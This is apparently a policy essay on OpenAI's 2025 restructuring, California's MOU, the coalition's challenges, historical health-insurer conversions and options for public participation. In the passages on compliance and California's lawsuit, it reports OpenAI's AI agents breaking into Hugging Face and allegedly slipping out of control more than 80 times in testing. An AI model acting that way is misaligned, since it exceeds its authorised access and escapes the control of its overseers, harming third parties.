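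California's position is weaker. The MOU mentions Bonta's "advisors" but does not name them or describe their work. In paragraph 22 he agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representations, which apparently included a statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. In paragraph 28 he stated that he was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations. He can charge the nonprofit for experts only on later transactions, so he could not use that right to pay for a valuation of this one.

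The coalition would therefore be wrong to suggest that nobody independent examined the deal, but it is right that neither the MOU nor Delaware's announcement contains an independent finding that the price was fair.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's lawyers, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2025 without properly evaluating what it got in return, according to Piedmont Exedra. A lawyer for Microsoft, a co-defendant, replied that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job.

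John Coates, a Harvard law professor, disputed that the deals were unfair to the nonprofit and said some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, Local News Matters reported. That criticism of Schizer is fair, but it does not show that 26% was the right number.

Musk wanted up to $134 billion for the nonprofit and an order unwinding the recapitalization, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the case did not settle whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

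### The coalition asks Bonta to reopen the deal

The trial gave the coalition sworn testimony and private messages of a kind it had no right to see during the attorneys general's reviews. On 6 May 2026, during the trial, the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it wanted an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the nonprofit's governance protected the nonprofit from conflicts of interest. The coalition cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board.

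Later that month the coalition wrote again about OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from Cerebras, a chip company. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reported that the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and asked Bonta to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. The shareholdings show a conflict of interest, but they don't show that OpenAI overpaid or that the three men took part in the decision. The coalition also relied on a section of California's nonprofit law that might not apply to a Delaware charity.

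Bonta could not cancel the MOU alone, because both parties have to agree in writing to end it (paragraph 27). But his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, and he reserved all his rights. Aguilar's suggestion in May that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" was therefore the coalition's best legal argument for reopening the deal. To support it, the coalition would need to know what OpenAI had told Bonta's office, which is not public.

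In July, Aguilar and Bracy reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in response to a public records request. They did not describe its scope. The confirmation is notable because the office normally declines to discuss investigations, but it does not show that Bonta was acting on the coalition's letters. By then the coalition had also asked the federal Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the share sale or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks.

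### Has OpenAI kept to the terms?

Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in its September 2026 review. It rated five as compliant and found no definite violations. It rated another eight as "presumed compliant", often because there was no public evidence either way. For example, there is no public information on how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorney general's office or what they discuss.

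The best evidence that the safety committee works came from Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. He was under oath, but he is not a neutral witness, and Not For Private Gain still lacked details of when and why the committee had used its powers.

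Not For Private Gain rated three commitments as potentially broken: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the PBC's duty to give the nonprofit the resources it needs, and the independence of the PBC's board. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety", even though a committee of the nonprofit can stop the PBC from releasing a model.

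The nonprofit has been slow to make grants too. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, without a timetable. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is about 0.5% of the value of its stake. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year. Some delay is understandable, since most of the nonprofit's wealth is in shares of a company that has not gone public.

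OpenAI met one deadline on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. Paragraph 14 required one nonprofit-only director besides Kolter within a year. Read literally, the California text requires a "current" director, and Christiano was not a director in October 2025. Delaware's version simply requires two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board.

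The coalition accepted that the appointment met the requirement. Its one-year *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. The coalition called the appointment last-minute, although OpenAI made it about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano's safety background also fits what Not For Private Gain had asked for in a new director.

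The coalition was harsher on safety and less careful. It criticized OpenAI for removing "safety" from its mission statement, whereas Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The MOU protects the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so new wording elsewhere would not necessarily violate the MOU. The coalition also claimed that the MOU requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but paragraph 13 more loosely requires the PBC to provide whatever the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission.

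OpenAI had not published its first annual report when Not For Private Gain finished its review, more than a month before the first year ended. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover what the safety committee did before and after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about earlier safety failures.

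### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

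On its first page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only California's unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, so the suit does not appear to rest on charity law or the MOU. Bonta could have brought such claims against a company that had never been a charity. The defendants are the PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, so part of any penalty might come from the charitable assets that his office is supposed to protect.

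The allegations still overlap with the MOU, because Bonta's lawyers describe a company that put growth ahead of safety, which paragraph 8 was meant to prevent. But to prove a breach of that paragraph, they would probably have to show what the directors considered when making a particular decision. The MOU also sets no penalties, while the complaint seeks civil penalties and an injunction. Either could explain why Bonta sued under other laws.

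The lawyers also allege that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. They say OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, they cast doubt on an agreement in which Bonta relied on OpenAI to tell his office the relevant facts.

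The complaint's opening pages are about security failures and misleading statements, not the valuation or the conflicts of interest that the coalition asked Bonta to investigate in May.

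## Should the law require public participation?

EyesOnOpenAI modeled its main demand, that an independent organization hold the charitable assets, on the case of Blue Cross of California, KPBS (2025) reported. Blue Cross was a nonprofit health insurer that became a for-profit company in the 1990s. Public Citizen (2024) had already told Bonta that the Blue Cross conversion was perhaps "the key precedent". Another insurer, Health Net, had converted a few years before Blue Cross. In both cases charities received far more than the company first offered, but it is less clear how much of the increase was due to outside groups.

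### Health Net and Blue Cross

Health Net was a health maintenance organization (HMO), which provides care through certain doctors and hospitals for a flat fee. In 1991 its managers asked California's Department of Corporations, which regulated HMOs, to let them buy it and run it for profit. State law required an HMO converting to for-profit status to give its full market value to charity. Health Net put that value at $108 million, and the managers planned to invest $1.5 million of their own.

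The filing was open to the public, but Health Net did not announce it. When details came out, Harry Snyder of Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, said the figure was at least tens of millions of dollars too low. The department postponed its decision. Health Net's chairman blamed "considerable political pressure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, but a department official said he had questions of his own.

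Rival companies then made offers that had reached $300 million by November, while Health Net had raised its own figure to $127 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Chief Tackles New Job, HMO Buyout Plan* (1991). Thomas Sayles, the commissioner handling the case, was refusing to meet Health Net, the bidders or anyone else about it.

Health Net eventually gave a new foundation $300 million in cash and 80% of the new company. A codirector of Consumers Union's West Coast office, writing in The American Prospect in 1996, said the public got eight to nine times the original offer, a figure that includes later growth in the value of the shares. Gary Yates and Thomas David, who ran the new foundation, wrote in a column for Grantmakers In Health that it received three times the first offer, "largely as the result of public scrutiny".

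The cash payment matched the highest outside bid, so the bidders probably influenced the price more than the critics did. The critics may have had the most effect by delaying the decision until the bids arrived. The department had approved 28 earlier HMO conversions, some at very low prices. It let PacifiCare convert in 1984 at a value of $360,000, and less than a year later the company's market value was $45 million.

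Blue Cross tried to avoid endowing a foundation. It proposed a "restructuring" that would move about 90% of its assets into a new for-profit company, WellPoint. The nonprofit would survive and own most of WellPoint's shares, so Blue Cross argued that it was not converting. Consumers Union and others objected, but the department approved the plan in December 1992.

A state legislator, Phil Isenberg, later got Blue Cross to promise at least $5 million a year to charity for 20 years. Then in August 1993 a new commissioner, Gary Mendoza, asked Blue Cross how it would meet its charitable obligations and rejected its answers as inadequate. Consumer groups backed him with protest letters, petitions and legal analyses. Unions and the state medical association joined them later.

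In September 1994 Blue Cross offered to give all of the nonprofit's assets to a foundation, but Blue Cross's own directors would run it and it could spend money on election campaigns. Consumers Union called for public hearings and an independent foundation (Los Angeles Times, *Blue Cross Charity Plan*, 1994). Blue Cross eventually gave more than $3.2 billion to two foundations (Community Catalyst, *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets*, 2004). Most directors of the larger one, The California Endowment, were new and independent. Former Blue Cross directors kept a majority on the other's board, but that foundation could not lobby or take part in politics.

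Consumer groups had opposed the plan in 1992 and lost. They succeeded only after a commissioner reopened the question, and they seem to have influenced who would control the money more than the decision to pay it. The Consumers Union codirector described their campaign in some detail without mentioning a public hearing. Both cases are therefore better evidence for public pressure than for a formal procedure.

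### California's rule for health facilities

Since 1997, a nonprofit that runs a hospital or similar facility in California has needed the attorney general's written consent before transferring a material amount of its assets, or control of them, to a for-profit company. A later amendment extended the rule to transfers between nonprofits. The rule also covers nonprofits from other states that run such facilities, so a nonprofit can't avoid it by incorporating in Delaware.

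Under the State of California's Corporations Code, the review works as follows:

- The nonprofit sends the attorney general a notice of the deal, and the attorney general makes the public parts available as soon as practicable.
- The attorney general holds at least one public meeting in the facility's county before deciding, or even before waiving the review.
- At least 14 days before the meeting, the attorney general announces it in a local newspaper and notifies the county's board of supervisors. The announcement must appear in English, the main languages spoken at the facility and the languages that the state's Medi-Cal health program requires for that county.
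- The attorney general decides within 90 days of the notice, with one possible extension of 45 days.
- The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

The attorney general may consider anything relevant, including whether the price is fair, whether insiders benefit and how the deal would affect local care. Hospital neighbors get notice, documents and a hearing, but the sections do not require anyone to answer the public's comments, and they let only the attorney general enforce the conditions.

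Under the regulations, a consultant also writes an independent report on how a deal would affect health care, and the office posts it online so the public can respond to more than the hospital's own account. An equivalent for OpenAI would have been for Bonta to publish an independent valuation before he decided.

The MOU repeats part of this law. It lets the California Attorney General charge the OpenAI nonprofit for "actual, reasonable, direct costs incurred in reviewing, evaluating, and making the determination", the same words that the health law uses for hospitals. Whoever drafted the MOU apparently worked from the health law. The MOU applies that law's clause on experts to future transactions but leaves out its provision for a public meeting.

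### Do public meetings change decisions?

There is little direct evidence from California. The California Attorney General's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for changing the health rules argued that wider access to documents would let people participate "in a meaningful way", but it did not rely on any study. It also noted that the office receives fewer than six hospital notices in a typical year, so there are few cases to learn from.

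Colorado offers a clearer test. In July 1999 the state's insurance commissioner, William Kirven, approved, without a hearing, new bylaws for a foundation that was to receive the proceeds of Blue Cross's conversion. The bylaws took away a community committee's role in choosing the foundation's directors. Consumer groups protested, Kirven held a hearing, and the groups then reached a settlement with the governor's office and the foundation. The settlement had the committee nominate three people for each vacancy and required the governor to choose from its list. The same groups later argued in court that the sale price was $5 million too low, and they lost.

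Washington State went further in 2003, when its insurance commissioner let more than two dozen people and organizations become formal parties to the review of another insurer, Premera Blue Cross. They could obtain documents, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. To keep this manageable, he sorted them into five groups with one lead attorney each. Washington and Alaska both rejected the conversion, according to Consumer Reports' *Nonprofit Conversion*, a guide for community groups. But the commissioners might have rejected it even without this participation.

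A hearing can also be a formality. When the insurer Anthem bought WellPoint in 2004, California's managed-care regulator at first planned no hearing, breaking with nearly a decade of practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Hearing on HMO Acquisition*. It later held one, but its director did not attend and the public could not question officials. Advocates called the hearing "a sham", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Patients, Taxpayers Criticize Anthem/WellPoint Merger Over Higher Premiums, Unpaid Taxes, Executive Compensation*. The director later set conditions meant to stop the companies from using customers' premiums to pay for the merger, including larger reserves and quarterly audits, according to KFF Health News' *California Insurance Commissioner Blocks Part of Anthem-WellPoint Deal*. It is unclear whether the hearing prompted these conditions.

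Advocates wrote much of this history, and they had reason to stress their successes. Still, the cases suggest that participation works best when people can see the documents and officials are willing to change their plans.

### Does the comparison fit OpenAI?

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the comparison failed because the nonprofit was not converting and because the 1990s cases relied on a law that covers only health facilities.

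Blue Cross also said that it was restructuring, not converting, and that its nonprofit would continue to exist. California accepted that argument in 1992 and later abandoned it. OpenAI's version is stronger in that its nonprofit has explicit power over the PBC's board and mission, but weaker in that the nonprofit has about 26% of the PBC, whereas the Blue Cross nonprofit kept 80% of WellPoint's shares.

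The lawyers cited section 5914, which took effect in January 1997, after both the Health Net and Blue Cross deals. But they were right that regulators in those cases could rely on a specific statute. California's HMO law required the full market value to go to charity, and no similar law covers AI companies. The precedent therefore helps the coalition argue for a new law more than it shows what Bonta had to do.

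A law for AI charities worded like the health rule would probably have covered OpenAI's recapitalization. The health rule applies when a nonprofit sells, transfers or exchanges a material amount of its assets, whether or not anyone calls the deal a conversion. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would "exchange" its economic interests for shares in the PBC. Such a law might also have required a public meeting before the 2019 transfer to the capped-profit arm, when outsiders could have influenced the original terms.

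The "affected community" is harder to identify for an AI lab than for a hospital. A hospital's neighbors know how far away the next emergency room is and which patients would struggle to reach it. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, but a meeting in San Francisco would draw mostly Californians, few of whom would know what the nonprofit's stake was worth or how its safety committee worked. The MOU partly avoids this problem by stating that the nonprofit's charitable assets in California "benefit the People of California".

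No coalition represents all of humanity, which is a reason not to treat one as the public's representative, but the attorney general could still hear from coalitions. The attorney general doesn't represent humanity either, since only Californians elect that official. Written comments would at least be open to people outside California, including AI researchers who could never attend a county meeting.

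### The case for participation

Private bargaining can lead an attorney general to pursue the state's interests instead of the charity's. The MOU's opening paragraphs mention jobs, economic growth and tax revenue for California. OpenAI's promise to stay in the state helped clear the way for the deal, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Pledge to Stay in California Helped Clear Path*, which summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report on private talks between Altman and Bonta. That promise benefits California but does little for the rest of humanity. Public comment might not have changed the promise, but critics could have asked before the deal closed whether Bonta had accepted weaker terms elsewhere in return.

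In a more serious case, New York's legislature made itself the main beneficiary of the charitable assets when Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield converted. In *The Common Law Power of the Legislature*, Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005) criticized the attorney general for defending the state rather than the public's interest in those assets. Their article is about insurers, not AI companies, and their criticism does not imply that they would support a formal role for coalitions.

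Legal scholars who commented on OpenAI, such as Schizer, Coates and Bartlett, discussed the price or the safety committee rather than public participation. Frazier doubted that attorneys general have enough resources, which might support letting outsiders help, though he preferred a federal charter.

Outsiders can also supply information. If the petitioners had seen OpenAI's contracts, they might have dropped their weaker claims or found better ones, and they could have checked what OpenAI was telling Bonta.

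### Objections

In a public review, OpenAI would still have to protect trade secrets, investors' terms and security information that could help an attacker. Health regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. A Colorado hearing officer weighed Blue Cross's confidentiality claims against the public's right to know and released most of the documents. A New Jersey court sided with community groups seeking records of a conversion that the state attorney general had helped approve in private. An AI company would have more to withhold than an insurer, but its valuation report and board resolutions would rarely need to stay entirely secret.

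**Delay.** A long review could have endangered the investments that depended on OpenAI's new structure. But the hospital timetable allows at most 135 days from a complete notice, and a similar review would have fitted within the time Bonta's review took if the period had started when OpenAI announced its plan. Starting it with the formal notice in October 2025 would only have delayed a nearly settled deal.

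OpenAI's lawyers complained that the petitioners' claims echoed those of competitors who would gain from its downfall. Musk is an obvious example. But a regulator can use a competitor's information without trusting its motives, and Health Net's rivals produced the best evidence of the company's value. The risk that rivals will misuse the process grows if participants can demand documents or sue, so those rights need tighter limits than the right to comment.

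EyesOnOpenAI is an unelected coalition, and its members disagree with the safety advocates about what matters most. A formal voice could favor organizations with the staff to use it. But the attorney general would still make the decision, and would hear from people besides the company and its advisers.

Some of the coalition's signers could have received the assets they wanted moved. Health conversions raised the same conflict of interest. Yates and David wrote that their foundation, created through Health Net's conversion, gave Consumers Union two grants to support its scrutiny of later conversions. The grants may have been a good use of the money, but they also show how groups that benefited from one conversion can finance campaigns over the next. Participants could disclose their funding and any wish to receive assets. Banning them from receiving any would address the conflict more directly,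 though it might keep out the most experienced groups.

Yates and David also thought the public's role should end once the attorney general approves a deal, after which the new foundation's trustees should run it like any other. This approach fits a foundation that only makes grants, but it fits OpenAI less well because its nonprofit is supposed to supervise a powerful company indefinitely.

### Possible designs

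| Design | What outsiders would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period | Time to respond to a published plan, from anywhere | The attorney general could ignore the comments |
| Public meeting | A chance to address officials in person | Favors local, organized groups and can become a formality |
| Published reasons | An explanation of the price and the conditions | Comes too late to change the decision |
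| Advisory seat | Access to information after the deal closes | Someone must choose the members, who may have to keep secrets |
| Limited standing | A way to act if the attorney general does not | Lawsuits are slow, costly and useful to rivals |

A comment period and a published explanation of the decision would work best together, because an official who must answer the main objections has to read them. Both would also cost little. A public meeting would probably add less to a review of an AI company than to a review of a hospital, because fewer of the relevant facts are local.

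Public Citizen proposed something close to an advisory seat in September 2024, when it expected OpenAI to become fully for-profit. OpenAI would have paid for an independent board of experts to track its progress toward AGI. The board would have sent detailed reports to the attorney general and published brief ones to protect trade secrets. The proposal gave community groups no seats, and they would add little to a technical review of AI models. They might contribute more to decisions about how the nonprofit spends its money, as the Colorado committee did by nominating a foundation's directors.

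Standing to sue is the hardest form of participation to design, but a Connecticut case shows why it can matter. In 1997 the state's attorney general stepped aside from a case involving Blue Cross because the insurer had helped his office with tobacco litigation. A coalition of advocacy and labor groups sued, as did the state comptroller and later a specially appointed attorney general. The insurer's new owner paid about $41 million to settle. For AI charities, a narrow right to sue might let a group enforce only the published conditions, and only after the attorney general had declined to act. A court could easily judge a suit over a missing annual report, but it would have more difficulty deciding whether directors had put the mission first.

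Any of these options would be more useful if groups could afford expert help. Consumer Reports notes that some California laws already provide for paying consumer groups that contribute to regulatory proceedings. Publishing the valuation that the nonprofit pays for would be a cheaper way to give every group the same information.

### Bills and ballot measures

California lawmakers briefly considered banning some nonprofit conversions and asset sales rather than opening their review to the public. In March 2025 Assemblymember Diane Papan rewrote a bill, AB 501, to stop certain large nonprofits from converting or selling more than $100 million in assets. The bill did not name OpenAI but would have applied to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025). On 3 April she replaced the entire text with provisions on aircraft liens, as Bloomberg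 Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported. AB 501 became law in September 2026 as a measure on false lawsuits and liens, according to CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026).

A proposed ballot measure came closer to providing a formal voice. Poornima Ramarao filed it in December 2025 with the backing of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and the first version could have reversed conversions dating back to January 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. The amended text, *California Charitable Assets Protection Act* (Ramarao, 2026), proposed a seven-member state board to oversee research charities that had converted or had kept control of a for-profit company. The board would have had to follow the state's open-meeting and public-records laws, and private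 parties could have helped enforce charitable commitments.

Ramarao's text also states that a mission as broad as benefiting humanity needs interpretation "through a transparent process" that draws on the public's ideas. But five statewide officials would have appointed the board, mainly from a list of experts. AI safety and technology policy groups would have helped to choose that list, while community coalitions would have had no guaranteed role.

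The measure needed 546,651 valid signatures by late June 2026 to reach the November ballot, and it is unclear whether the campaign collected them. The Legislative Analyst's Office also reviewed a proposal for a commission that would approve AI companies' plans for meeting their public commitments. The commission would have held yearly competitions for the public to suggest better plans. Both measures would have created new agencies, a much larger step than extending the hospital rules to AI charities.
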